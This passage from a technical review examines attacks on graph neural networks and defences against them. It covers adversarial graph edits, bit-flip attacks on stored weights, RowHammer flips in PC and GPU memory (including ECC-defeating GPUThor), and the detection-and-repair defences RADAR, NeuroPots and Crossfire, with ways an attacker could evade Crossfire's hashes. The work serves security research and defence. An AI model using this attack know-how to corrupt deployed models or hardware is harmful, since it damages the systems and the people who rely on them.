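| Soft medoid with diffusion, T = 1 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 82.3% |
| Soft medoid with diffusion, T = 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 77.0% |

The score is the share of nodes with a correct and certified prediction, summed over different numbers of added edges. The soft medoid tripled it at T = 0.2 and more than doubled it at T = 1 with no loss of accuracy compared with the plain GCN. For nodes with few neighbours, the improvement was up to eightfold. But even the best network's correct predictions were certified against fewer than one added edge on average. The soft medoid was also less robust to changes in node features, and a training epoch took 211 milliseconds, compared with 7 for the GCN with diffusion.

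### Adaptive attacks and later evaluations

Geisler and colleagues also tested actual attacks, but these were transfer attacks, which reuse edits found on a different network. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) designed adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, for seven popular defences they had chosen before running any experiments. One was the soft median, a successor to the soft medoid. The soft median weights neighbours by their distance from the median of each entry, and *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) had proved that it has the same breakdown point as the soft medoid.

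The soft median defence removes some edges before the network runs, so the attacker has no gradients for them. Mujkanovic and colleagues switched this filter off while searching for edits, then back on to measure the damage. They found that deleting edges was disproportionately effective against the soft median. This fits the theory, since deleting a genuine neighbour brings false ones closer to a majority, as adding a false one does.

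Adaptive attacks lowered the measured robustness of the seven defences by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN under attacks on the whole test set. The soft median was one of two that kept some advantage in certain settings, though a smaller one than originally reported. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the more accurate defences also tended to be more robust. Within the soft medoid, however, lowering the temperature traded accuracy for robustness.

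Later evaluations have not overturned this conclusion. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran over 453,000 experiments and found that the choice of target nodes can distort comparisons. Earlier tests included too few nodes with many neighbours, and such nodes are harder to attack. With one changed edge per target on Cora, the strongest attack on a trained GCN succeeded on 32% of targets, compared with 8% for the strongest attack on GNNGuard, which filters out dissimilar neighbours. But Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks designed to circumvent a particular defence, so the GNNGuard result does not resolve the objection from 2023.

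Median aggregation now mostly serves as a baseline. *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) found on four datasets that a median-based GCN was more stable under edge edits than ordinary networks, but well behind a method that retrieves relevant nodes from elsewhere in the graph.

*Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation* (2026) replaces the mean with an expectile, the point at which the total distance to the elements above it, multiplied by a level τ, equals the total distance to those below it, multiplied by 1 − τ. The network learns τ, and τ = 0.5 gives the mean. The paper calls the expectile a robust alternative to the mean, but its breakdown point is still 1/n. At τ = 0.1, adding 100 to {{1, 1, 2}} moves the expectile from 1.05 to 4.9, and adding 1,000 instead moves it to 37. Adding −100 moves it to −74.7, while the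 mean falls only to −24.

### Whether expressivity and robustness must trade off

Geisler and colleagues called their work orthogonal to that of Xu and colleagues, who had looked for the most expressive aggregators. Whether robustness and expressive power conflict depends on what robustness means. It could mean that a small edit to the input changes a network's output only slightly, that different graphs keep different outputs, or that the network still works after some of its weights change.

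The clearest argument for a trade-off comes from graph filters. A linear graph filter splits the values on a graph's nodes into components, each belonging to an eigenvalue λ of a matrix that describes the graph, and multiplies each component by a factor h(λ). If an edit increases all edge weights by 1%, the eigenvalue 1 moves by 0.01 but the eigenvalue 10 moves by 0.1. A filter that is stable under such edits must therefore be flatter at large eigenvalues. *Discriminability of Single-Layer Graph Neural Networks* (2020) expresses this as

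|λ · h′(λ)| ≤ C,

where a smaller C means greater stability. With C = 0.1, the factor can change by up to 0.069 between the eigenvalues 1 and 2, but by less than 0.01 between 10 and 11. A stable filter can thus hardly distinguish two signals whose differences lie at large eigenvalues.

This limit applies to linear filters. *Graph Neural Networks* (2020) argues that a nonlinear activation spreads part of the signal to smaller eigenvalues, where the next filter can separate it without becoming unstable. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2019) also presents nonlinearity as the remedy. These results are about telling apart signals on a single graph rather than telling apart graphs, so they are only indirectly relevant to the WL test.

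An aggregator can be stable without merging neighbourhoods, as the decimal encoding from the first section shows. It adds up 10^(−z) for each element z, which gives every neighbourhood a different sum, yet one more neighbour changes the sum by at most 0.1. For example, adding element 100 to {{1, 1, 2}} changes the sum from 0.21 to 0.21 + 10^(−100). These sums differ in exact arithmetic, but a computer with limited precision rounds them to the same number and so merges the two neighbourhoods.

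Lipschitz bounds control the size of these differences. The upper bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition limits the effect of small edits. *The Weisfeiler-Lehman Distance* (2023) proves that a family of message-passing networks can have such an upper bound and still separate everything that a particular WL-based distance separates. The bi-Lipschitz network of Sverdlov and colleagues also has the lower bound and performs about as well as standard networks on several ordinary tasks. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) proposes orthonormal weight matrices to make GCNs more robust to feature changes while maintaining their expressive power. Multiplying by a square orthonormal matrix preserves all distances, so it neither amplifies an attack nor merges two vectors.

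Merging neighbourhoods does not guarantee stability. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) found networks with mean aggregation more vulnerable than the other types it tested, even though the mean discards the number of neighbours a node has.

Stability and accuracy still conflict when a small edit changes the correct answer. In chemistry, for example, an activity cliff is a pair of molecules with similar structures but very different potency. Injectivity does not cause this conflict, and an aggregator that merges the two molecules must give the wrong answer for at least one of them.

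None of these guarantees covers changed weights. Even if a layer is both injective and stable under edits to the graph, a single bit flip that turns a stored weight of 64 into 0 can make it give different inputs the same output. Kummer describes a trade-off between efficiency, expressivity and robustness in his thesis, but leaves the theory of when it holds to future work.

### A readout tested against both kinds of attack

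Kummer also suggests that defences against graph edits might protect against bit flips, and cites *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, 2025) as a first indication. The paper's method, RS-Pool, leaves message passing unchanged and replaces the readout. It arranges the final node vectors as the rows of a matrix H and represents the graph by τ · v₁, where τ is a scale factor and v₁ is the dominant right singular vector of H. This vector gives the direction that maximises the sum of the squared lengths of the node vectors' projections onto it.

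If an attack changes H to H′, the angle θ between the old and new directions satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖H − H′‖ / (σ₁ − σ₂),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values of H. The direction is therefore stable if one direction clearly dominates. With a fixed τ, the output can never move by more than 2τ, however large the attack. In their experiments, however, Ennadir and colleagues set τ to σ₁ divided by a constant, so an attack that changes σ₁ also changes the scale.

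RS-Pool merges graphs on purpose, as robust aggregators merge neighbourhoods. If the final node vectors were still one-hot atom labels, the dominant direction would be the most common element, and the largest singular value, σ₁, would be the square root of its count. Apart from hydrogen, ethane has two carbon atoms, and ethanol has two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom. RS-Pool would therefore give both molecules the same vector, while a sum would separate them. Message passing normally mixes the labels before the readout, so real collisions are harder to predict.

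RS-Pool did well against graph edits. When a gradient-based attack changed up to 30% of the edges, a two-layer GCN with RS-Pool kept 30.4% accuracy on the protein dataset D&D, compared with 6.7% for a sum and 16.6% for the best alternative. D&D has two classes, so an accuracy of 6.7% means the attack moved most graphs across the decision boundary rather than merging them. Robust layers alone did not prevent this. With soft median aggregation, accuracy on D&D was 14.9% with a sum readout and 54.3% with RS-Pool.

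Ennadir and colleagues then attacked GINs with a version of IBFA adapted to floating-point weights. The clean accuracies in the next table come from their separate GIN experiment, which did not include NCI1.

| Dataset | Sum, clean | Sum, after flips | RS-Pool, clean | RS-Pool, after flips | Best other readout, after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 75.6% | 57.0% | 70.1% | 69.6% | 66.7% |
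| D&D | 73.5% | 59.8% | 70.9% | 68.3% | 63.6% |
| ER_MD | 68.2% | 55.2% | 63.6% | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| NCI1 | – | 64.7% | – | 66.0% | 65.9% |

RS-Pool had the highest accuracy after the flips on all four datasets, but its lead on ER_MD and NCI1 was far smaller than the standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.5 points. On PROTEINS, the standard deviation of the best alternative was 4.7 points, so only the lead on D&D is clear. The results support Kummer's cautious reading that one component can help against both kinds of attack. They do not show that RS-Pool preserves expressivity, because Ennadir and colleagues measured accuracy, not how many graphs each network could still tell apart.

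They also did not design an attack around the singular vector, although its dependence on the gap between σ₁ and σ₂ suggests one. For example, suppose a molecule has three carbon and two oxygen atoms, and the last layer multiplies each one-hot label by a weight stored in int8 as 63. Carbon dominates, with a total squared length of 3 · 63² = 11,907 against 7,938 for oxygen. Flipping the bit worth 64 in oxygen's weight raises the weight to 127 and oxygen's total to 32,258, which turns the dominant direction by 90 degrees, from carbon to oxygen.

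## Causing the bit flips in real hardware

The attacks on weights described so far assume that an attacker can flip chosen bits in a memory chip. The best-known way to do this is RowHammer, which exploits a weakness in DRAM, the memory where computers and graphics cards hold the data they are using.

### Why memory cells flip without being written

A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge. The charge leaks, so the memory must refresh every row of cells regularly. In GDDR6, the memory of many graphics cards, this happens at least every 32 milliseconds. Each access to a row also disturbs the neighbouring rows slightly and makes their cells leak faster. After enough accesses between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell may lose so much charge that the chip reads the wrong value. In some cells a full charge stands for 1 and in others for 0, so flips occur in both directions. The program that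 causes the flip never writes to the affected cell and needs no permission to access it.

The minimum number of accesses needed to flip a bit has fallen from 139,000 in DDR3, an older generation of PC memory, to 10,000 in its successor DDR4, according to figures cited in *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025). But only a small share of cells is weak enough to flip at all, and the attacker cannot choose which. To change a particular bit of a weight, the attacker has to get that bit stored in a weak cell that flips in the right direction.

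### Where the budget of 24 to 50 flips comes from

Kummer and colleagues write that an attacker can make at most 24 to 50 precise bit flips within several hours, and they call the thousands of flips that PBFA would need impractical. They cite two papers for this limit, but neither paper measured a limit.

The number 24 comes from *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020). *DeepHammer* attacked twelve combinations of network and dataset, all with 8-bit weights, on a PC with an Intel i7-3770 processor and DDR3 memory. The networks classified images or spoken commands. Reducing them to guessing took at least 2 flips, for MobileNet-V2, and at most 24, for ResNet-18. Making 13 flips in the image network VGG-16 took 66 seconds, and making 20 took 96. Finding the weak cells took about five hours for each of the memory's banks, but the attacker can do this in advance.

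The number 50 comes from *Aegis*, in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a defence against a stronger attacker than the one in *DeepHammer*. They estimated that 50 flips would take several hours. On a physical PC, they flipped ten bits in the last layer of an image classifier, taking tens to hundreds of seconds per flip. They do not state what type of memory the PC had. The flips planted a backdoor that made the classifier assign 77.8% of images with a certain pattern to a class the attacker chose.

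IBFA's average of fewer than 33 flips is therefore within what Wang and colleagues assumed, but it can exceed the number either group actually flipped. Time would not be the obstacle. At the five seconds per flip that Yao and colleagues needed for VGG-16, 33 flips would take less than three minutes, and the 953 flips that PBFA needed on ogbg-molhiv about 80 minutes.

The supply of suitable cells is a more serious limit. Operating systems place data in memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, and a bit keeps its position within the page wherever the page is placed. Each flip the attacker wants therefore needs a weak cell at one specific position out of 32,768. Yao and colleagues used a very vulnerable memory module with about 600,000 weak cells, an average of about 18 per position. When they kept only a random 0.1% of these cells, most positions had none. Their search, which considers only bits that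 the memory can flip, still succeeded against two of four networks but failed against VGG-16 and ResNet-20. They attribute the failure on ResNet-20 to its small size, since its 270,000 weights fill only about 66 pages.

Graph networks are often small too. The int8 GCN that Kummer and colleagues trained on Cora would fill about 49 memory pages, and their GIN for ogbg-molhiv about 461. Because *DeepHammer* flips at most one bit per page, it could not make PBFA's 953 flips in that GIN. This is a better reason than the budget to judge PBFA impractical there. IBFA's flips could fit if they fall in different pages and each has a matching weak cell, but IBFA's search does not account for either condition.

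### Flips in graphics memory

Neural networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar were the first to cause RowHammer flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6. They found eight flips in the four memory banks they tested, with error correction switched off. They found none on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, which uses a different type of memory. The attacker has to share the card with the victim, as can happen when a cloud provider lets several users take turns on it.

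The eight bit flips that Lin and colleagues found were enough to ruin image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. In this format, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.37 becomes about 24,000. A single flip of this kind reduced the accuracy of five ImageNet classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing. The attackers did not have to hit a particular weight, so they moved the model to a random position in memory between attempts. On average, they destroyed more than 99% of the original accuracy within eight attempts. Flips in the bits that store a weight's digits had almost no effect. None of the eight flips fell on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, although Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find one that did.

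The same eight flips pose less of a threat to an int8 network. Each int8 weight occupies one byte, and four of the flips were in a byte's two highest bits, so they could change a stored integer by 64 or 128. But Yao and colleagues found that a single flip in a quantised network causes no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time. IBFA needs to flip a few dozen particular bits, which is impossible with only eight weak cells.

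Later attacks found many more weak cells. The table, based on a comparison in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), gives flips per gigabyte with error correction off.

| Attack | Graphics card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |
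| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

The highest figure is not far below the 550,000 flips per gigabyte reported for DDR4 in PCs. If an attacker had to match positions within 4,096-byte pages on these cards too, even the A4000 would have about two weak cells per position in every gigabyte. On such cards without error correction, a shortage of weak cells would no longer be a good reason to expect attackers to be limited to 50 flips.

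### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. *GPUThor*, by Lin and colleagues, reports that the cards tested appear to use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. This lets the memory controller correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three or more flips can cause an undetected wrong correction.

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to enable ECC on its workstation and data-centre cards, as reported in TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. ECC stopped the early attacks because their flips were so rare that two almost never fell in the same block.

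GPUThor causes enough flips for two or three to fall in the same block. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues tested four banks on each of the four cards and found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three, most of them on the A5000. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each error stops all running programs and makes the card unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues also gained full control of the computer with ECC on, partly because the card can still use corrupted data for a few milliseconds before it stops.

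ECC would still block IBFA in its present form. Each 16-byte block holds 16 int8 weights, and IBFA spreads its flips over at least four layers. The controller would correct any flip that is alone in its block. To change a weight unnoticed, the attacker would need at least three flips among the same 16 weights, and the controller could then make a wrong correction that alters another bit the search had not selected.

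*GPUBreach* (2026) describes bit flips in the tables that determine which program may access which part of a GPU's memory. These flips let an attacker read and write any of that memory, so they could replace a model's weights outright instead of searching for the best bits to flip. A limit on the number of flips would then make it harder to gain access, but would not limit the damage to the model afterward.

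NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, NVIDIA advises keeping ECC on, isolating the memory that devices can access, monitoring error reports and restricting untrusted programs. The last two matter more than before, because a double flip that ECC detects leaves a record, and GPUThor requires the attacker to run programs on the card.

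### The Gradual Bit-Flip Fault Attack

The Gradual Bit-Flip Fault Attack (GBFA) of Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao is a useful comparison with IBFA because it targets graph networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. They chose this format because several specialised chips for graph networks use it to preserve precision. The task is node classification on Cora and PubMed.

The attack first uses patterns in the chip's memory traffic, such as how much data it reads and writes, to identify which layer is running. A statistical model predicted the sequence of layers with an error rate of 2% to 6%. The attack then picks random weights within a chosen layer, ranks each weight's bits by gradient and flips at most one bit per weight. It then measures accuracy and tries more weights or another layer if accuracy hasn't dropped enough.

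In practice, GBFA needs about as much knowledge of the weights as IBFA does, although Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao call it a gray-box attack on the grounds that the attacker has no knowledge of the model. The attacker has the gradients, and computing them requires the weights, as it does in IBFA. The attack also checks each bit's current value before flipping it, as PBFA does, so the attacker must know those values. An attacker with this information would hardly need memory traffic to identify the layers.

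Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao also simulated the flips. They describe a chip based on an existing design, but they trained and attacked the networks in PyTorch, a software library, and report no flips in physical memory. Their physical access requirement therefore describes how someone might carry out the attack rather than something they report doing.

One flip in GraphSAGE's second (and last) layer lowered its accuracy on Cora from 79.8% to 66%, a relative loss of 17%. On PubMed, one flip in the same layer lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 71%. With 22 flips in the last layer, accuracy on Cora fell to 13%. Kazemi and Pudukotai Dinakarrao's *GBFA*, the version listed at the ISQED conference in 2026, reports reductions of up to 65%.

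At the lowest flip rates that reduced accuracy, GBFA lowered it by only one percentage point more than random flips did in five of six cases. The exception was GAT on Cora, where accuracy was 51% after GBFA and 74% after random flips. These figures are hard to reconcile with the results for single layers. For GIN on Cora, accuracy in this comparison was 63% after GBFA, but attacking any one of its first four layers at the same flip rate left accuracy between 33% and 58%.

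### Damage without lost injectivity

Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao attribute GIN's vulnerability to its reliance on injective aggregation, but did not test whether any nodes merged. Their results give little support to this explanation. GraphSAGE was also among the most vulnerable networks, although its usual aggregators, such as mean and maximum, are not injective even without an attack. In GIN on Cora, 40 flips in the third layer reduced accuracy from 64% to 33%, while flips in the last layer left it at 60%. If merged nodes were the main cause, the last layer should be especially sensitive, because no later layer can separate the nodes again.

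Large exponent changes are a simpler explanation. Suppose one flip raises a last-layer weight to about 1.3 × 10^38, as in the first section's example. The network multiplies this weight by a hidden value h and adds the result to a node's score for one class. Two nodes with h = 0.5 and h = 0.6 then have scores of about 6 × 10^37 and 8 × 10^37 for that class. The network assigns both nodes to that class, whatever their correct class, even though their scores still differ. A node with h = 0 keeps its old prediction. One flip can thus ruin many predictions in any kind of network without merging any nodes.

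Someone attacking a floating-point model therefore has little reason to look for flips that destroy injectivity. IBFA matters most for int8 networks, where no single weight can become so large, and for tasks that depend on graph structure, where PBFA performed poorly. Attacking an int8 network doesn't always require IBFA, since PBFA reduced the int8 GCN on Cora to guessing with nine flips.

Nobody appears to have carried out any of these attacks on a graph network in physical memory. In the thesis, Kummer knew of only two earlier studies of bit flips in graph networks by other groups, one on random faults and one on flips in floating-point exponents. IBFA and GBFA have been tested only by changing weights in software. The physical attacks by Yao, Wang, Lin and their colleagues all targeted image or speech classifiers. A physical test of IBFA would have to restrict the attack's search to bits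 that can be flipped in a real memory module, and nobody knows how many more flips the attack would then need.

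## Crossfire: detecting the flips and restoring the weights

A defender can detect changes to stored weights without knowing why an attack works, by keeping some record of the correct values where the attacker cannot reach it. Two defences for image networks, RADAR and NeuroPots, already did this. In *Crossfire*, Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) tested both on graph networks and combined their ideas in a new defence.

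### Two defences from image networks

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, started from a pattern in PBFA's choices. Of 1,000 flips in an int8 ResNet-20, all hit a weight's top bit and 84% hit weights between −32 and 32. RADAR therefore looks for changes of 128. It divides each layer's weights into groups, adds up each group to get a sum M, and stores two bits per group:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

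For M = 300, the two bits are 1 and 0. Flipping one top bit from 0 to 1 lowers M to 172, which gives 0 and 1. A second such flip lowers M to 44, which gives 0 and 0. But if the second flip instead goes from 1 to 0, M returns to 300 and the check misses both flips. RADAR therefore uses a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract, and it groups weights from scattered positions. Two flips in the same group still cancel for half of the possible sign patterns, but the attacker cannot tell which pairs cancel.

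When a group fails the check, RADAR sets all the weights in that group to zero, so their original values are lost. This does little harm if most of them were small. Ten PBFA flips cut the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.2%, and zeroing brought it back to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights and to 60.7% with groups of 512.

*NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) instead plants weights that attract a gradient-based search. It selects some neurons, multiplies each one's output by a factor γ, and divides the weights that receive this output by γ. The two changes cancel in the intact network, but a bit flip in one of the divided weights has γ times its usual effect. The table shows a weight of 8 with γ = 4 and a flip that adds 64.

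| Weight | Stored value | Input | Product | Stored value after flip | Product after flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 1 | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| Planted | 2 | 4 | 8 | 66 | 264 |

The loss gradient for the planted weight is also four times as large, so PBFA ranks it higher. The defender then only has to check the planted weights and can restore them from a protected copy. Rounding loses some precision, since a weight of 9 divided by 4 rounds to 2 and then acts like 8. Liu and colleagues mostly used smaller factors, between 1.1 and 3.

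On six image and speech networks, NeuroPots detected every attack. Against DeepHammer's version of the bit search, it brought accuracy back to within three percentage points of the original in 85% of cases. But the planted weights make a network easier to break. DeepHammer needed 16 flips on average to ruin the ordinary ResNet-20 and only 5 for the one with planted weights. NeuroPots also doesn't detect changes to weights other than the planted ones.

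### How Crossfire works

Crossfire starts from a trained int8 network and needs no retraining. It first prunes the network by setting the smallest 75% of the weights in each layer to zero. PBFA tends to target weights near zero, so pruning gives an attacker many more of these targets, which matter little to the network.

Crossfire then chooses which neurons to use as bait by running ten unlabelled graphs through the network, treating the network's predictions as labels, and selecting the neurons whose weights have the largest gradients. NeuroPots chooses its neurons at random. In the Crossfire experiments, the selected neurons made up 1%, 5% or 10% of each layer. Each selected neuron gets its own scaling factor between 1 and a maximum of γ · 1.1^l in layer l. With γ = 2, the maximum rises from 2.2 in layer 1 to 3.2 in layer 5.

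This draws attacks towards the later layers, which suits GIN because its readout also uses the sums from earlier layers. In a network whose readout uses only the last layer, it would draw attacks to where no later layer can undo a collision.

Finally, Crossfire stores a copy of the planted weights and a set of hashes. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it almost always changes when the data change. Crossfire computes a 4-byte hash of each weight matrix and a 2-byte hash of each row sum and column sum. While the network is in use, Crossfire checks only the matrix hashes. If one differs from its stored value, Crossfire uses the row and column hashes to locate the change.

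Suppose a weight matrix has the rows (37, 0, 0), (0, 0, −60) and (0, 12, 0), and an attacker flips the top bit of the first weight in row 2, changing it from 0 to −128. The sum of row 2 falls from −60 to −188, and the sum of column 1 falls from 37 to −91. The damaged weight is where this row and column cross.

Crossfire has three ways to repair such a weight. If it is a planted weight, Crossfire copies the original value back. If it is outside the matrix's original range of values, Crossfire undoes flips from the top bit down until the value is back in range. Here the range is −60 to 37, so Crossfire undoes the top bit of −128, which gives 0. If neither repair makes the matrix hash match, Crossfire sets the weight to zero. It then checks all the matrix hashes again. If they match, the network is back to its original state, and the defender does not need test data to confirm it.

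Quantisation stores a weight of 0 as the integer 0, so zeroing a pruned weight restores its original eight bits, whichever of them the attacker flipped. Zeroing a weight that was not pruned only limits the damage. For example, if a flip changes the 12 in row 3 to 28, which is within the range, zeroing it gives 0 instead of 12, and the final hash check fails.

The paper's example of the second repair does not work as intended. The permitted range is −50 to 60, and the damaged weight is −58, or 11000110 in binary. Clearing the top two bits one at a time gives 70 and then 6, which is treated as a possible original. But changing 6 into −58 takes two flips, and the method relies on two flips in one weight being rare. Within the permitted range, only −26, −42 and −50 could have become −58 through a single flip.

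The paper also describes this step as "unsetting" bits, which would only change 1s to 0s. That could not repair a −6 that became 122 when its top bit changed from 1 to 0. Kummer's thesis calls the step unflipping, which would turn 122 back into −6.

### Results

Kummer and colleagues tested the three defences on five-layer int8 GINs, using the six molecular datasets from the IBFA experiments. They attacked each network with PBFA or IBFA, flipping between 5 and 55 bits. The maximum is slightly above the 50 flips usually assumed to be feasible. They ran each setting ten times, for a total of 2,160 experiments. The next table averages their results over the six datasets.

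| Attack | Defence | Individual flips detected | Networks restored exactly | Share of original quality after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFA | Crossfire | 96% | 59% | 98% |
| PBFA | NeuroPots | 79% | 39% | 96% |
| PBFA | RADAR | 93% | 0% | 99% |
| IBFA | Crossfire | 96% | 31% | 98% |
| IBFA | NeuroPots | 46% | 9% | 87% |
| IBFA | RADAR | 82% | 0% | 96% |

All three defences detected at least one flip in nearly every attack, but they differed in how much they could repair. According to the abstract by Kummer and colleagues, Crossfire has a 21.8% higher probability of exact restoration than its competitors. Judging by the results for each dataset, this figure is in percentage points and compares Crossfire with NeuroPots. Over both attacks, Crossfire restored about 45% of the networks exactly and NeuroPots about 24%.

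The abstract also reports that Crossfire improves prediction quality after repair by 10.85%. Crossfire's advantage over RADAR averages less than one percentage point, so the 10.85% cannot refer to that comparison. Under PBFA, RADAR kept slightly more of the original quality than Crossfire did.

A network can therefore predict well without recovering its original weights. But prediction quality does not show whether the repaired network separates the same graphs as before the attack, and Kummer and colleagues did not count the graphs it separates. Only restoring the weights exactly guarantees that the network can again tell apart all the graphs it could before, whether or not the attack worked by breaking injectivity.

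How often exact restoration succeeded varied widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Crossfire, PBFA | NeuroPots, PBFA | Crossfire, IBFA | NeuroPots, IBFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbg-molpcba | 95% | 17% | 38% | 3% |
| ogbg-molmuv | 28% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| ogbg-molhiv | 78% | 63% | 18% | 10% |
| ogbg-moltoxcast | 80% | 52% | 25% | 8% |
| ogbg-moltox21 | 43% | 52% | 38% | 17% |
| ogbg-molbace | 30% | 35% | 48% | 10% |

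Crossfire did better than NeuroPots on every dataset under IBFA, but slightly worse on two under PBFA. More flips made exact restoration harder. After 15 IBFA flips, Crossfire restored 41% of the networks and NeuroPots 5%.

One likely reason for the failures is that several flips in one matrix are hard to locate. In the three-row example, suppose the attacker changes the first weight in row 2 and the last weight in row 1 from 0 to 32. Rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 3 now fail their checks. These rows and columns cross at four weights, two of which, 37 and −60, are intact. All four values are within the permitted range, so if Crossfire zeroes all four, it destroys the two intact weights.

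Three flips in different rows and columns produce nine suspect weights, six of which are intact. If the pruned weights are spread evenly, the chance that all six intact weights are zero is about 18%.

Crossfire may also make the initial damage worse. RADAR leaves the network unchanged, so its scores before repair show what the attacks do to an ordinary GIN. Before repair, the attacked network prepared by Crossfire scored lower than the ordinary GIN in 10 of the 12 combinations of attack and dataset, and the same in the other two. On ogbg-molhiv, for example, the AUROC after PBFA was 0.55 with Crossfire and 0.66 with RADAR.

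Kummer and colleagues report no significant increase in vulnerability, but they required a p-value below 0.001 and obtained 0.005. The increase would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. The bait therefore leaves the network more vulnerable if the repair fails or comes too late.

According to Kummer's thesis, Crossfire outperformed its competitors on several architectures, but the Crossfire paper reports results only for the five-layer GIN.

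The overhead is small for large matrices. A 300 × 300 matrix needs 1,204 bytes of hashes, or 1.3% of its own size, while a 32 × 32 matrix needs 132 bytes, or 13%. The copies of the planted weights add another 1% to 10%. RADAR, with the groups of 16 weights used in these experiments, always needs about 1.6%. Hashing took about a tenth as long as a very simple int8 graph layer.

### Testing the assumptions

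Crossfire needs storage that the attacker cannot alter. Kummer and colleagues suggest protected areas of a processor, such as Intel SGX or ARM TrustZone. Liu and colleagues propose the same for NeuroPots, but point out that newer RowHammer attacks can break SGX.

If secure storage is available, the defender could keep a complete copy of the model there. Kummer and colleagues consider reloading a clean model often inefficient and slow. This is more convincing for large networks than for their GIN for ogbg-molhiv, which takes up about 1.9 megabytes and should reload from ordinary flash storage in a few milliseconds. A full copy combined with matrix hashes would restore every weight exactly, without pruning or bait.

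Accidental hash collisions are not a serious problem. A 2-byte hash has a 1 in 65,536 chance of missing a random change, and a 4-byte hash has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance. In a test with random flips, 1-byte hashes missed up to 0.66% of the changes, while 2-byte and 3-byte hashes missed none.

But an attacker can choose flips that leave a sum unchanged. Suppose a row contains the weights 3 and −5. Flipping both top bits turns them into −125 and 123, which still add up to −2. Crossfire hashes only the sum, so the row hash stays the same no matter how good the hash function is. The matrix hash still reveals the attack, but the search for its location finds two damaged columns and no damaged row.

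An attacker who knows the weights could also try to find harmful flips that leave the matrix hash unchanged. The published formulas include no secret key, so the attacker can compute the hash for many combinations of flips and would expect to find a match after about 4.3 billion attempts. A longer hash or a secret key would prevent this with almost no overhead. The hashes also cover only the weight matrices. Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao mention an earlier attack that changes a single bias term, so a deployed system would have to hash the bias terms too.

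Kummer and colleagues did not test Crossfire against an attacker who tries to evade it, but Liu and colleagues ran such tests on NeuroPots. They selected neurons at random so that attackers could not avoid the bait by skipping the highest-ranked neurons. NeuroPots still detected every attack designed to evade it, but its recovery success rate fell from 85% to between 75% and 82%.

An attacker who knows exactly where the planted neurons are can bypass NeuroPots completely. In response, Liu and colleagues also used a scaling factor below 1 to make other sensitive neurons less attractive targets. On ResNet-20, this raised the number of flips such an attacker needed from 14 to 243.

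Crossfire selects the neurons with the largest gradients, and an attacker who has the weights can compute nearly the same ranking. Kummer argues in the thesis that Crossfire can in principle still detect the flips and restore the network, because it does not rely on the bait alone. Detection is plausible, but repair is not. An attacker can search only weights that are neither planted nor pruned, and only flips that keep each value within the permitted range. None of the three repairs then recovers the original value. Such an attack would probably need more flips, since Li and colleagues found that ruining ResNet-20 takes about 30 flips instead of 10 when the attacker cannot flip the top bit.

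Pruning can itself remove distinctions between graphs. Suppose a layer with four outputs has the weights (60, 3, −2, 1) for carbon and (60, −4, 2, 5) for nitrogen. Setting the 75% of weights smallest in magnitude to zero leaves (60, 0, 0, 0) for both elements, so the layer cannot distinguish them even before an attack. Crossfire does not retrain the network to adapt it to the pruning. The final hash check would still succeed, because it compares the weights with those of the pruned network, not the original.

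Pruning also lowers the number of flips that always suffice to merge nodes. In the seven-label example from the bounds, this number falls from 1,792 to 448 if 75% of the weights are already zero.

### Design choices that may prevent damage

A defender can also try to make a network harder to damage. Of the changes that Kummer and colleagues recommend in the bounds paper, replacing ReLU with SiLU has the best support. The link between feature dimensions and lost expressivity was very weak, and only the bounds support using dense features. For defenders who still want more feature dimensions, Kummer's thesis suggests computing extra node labels before the first layer.

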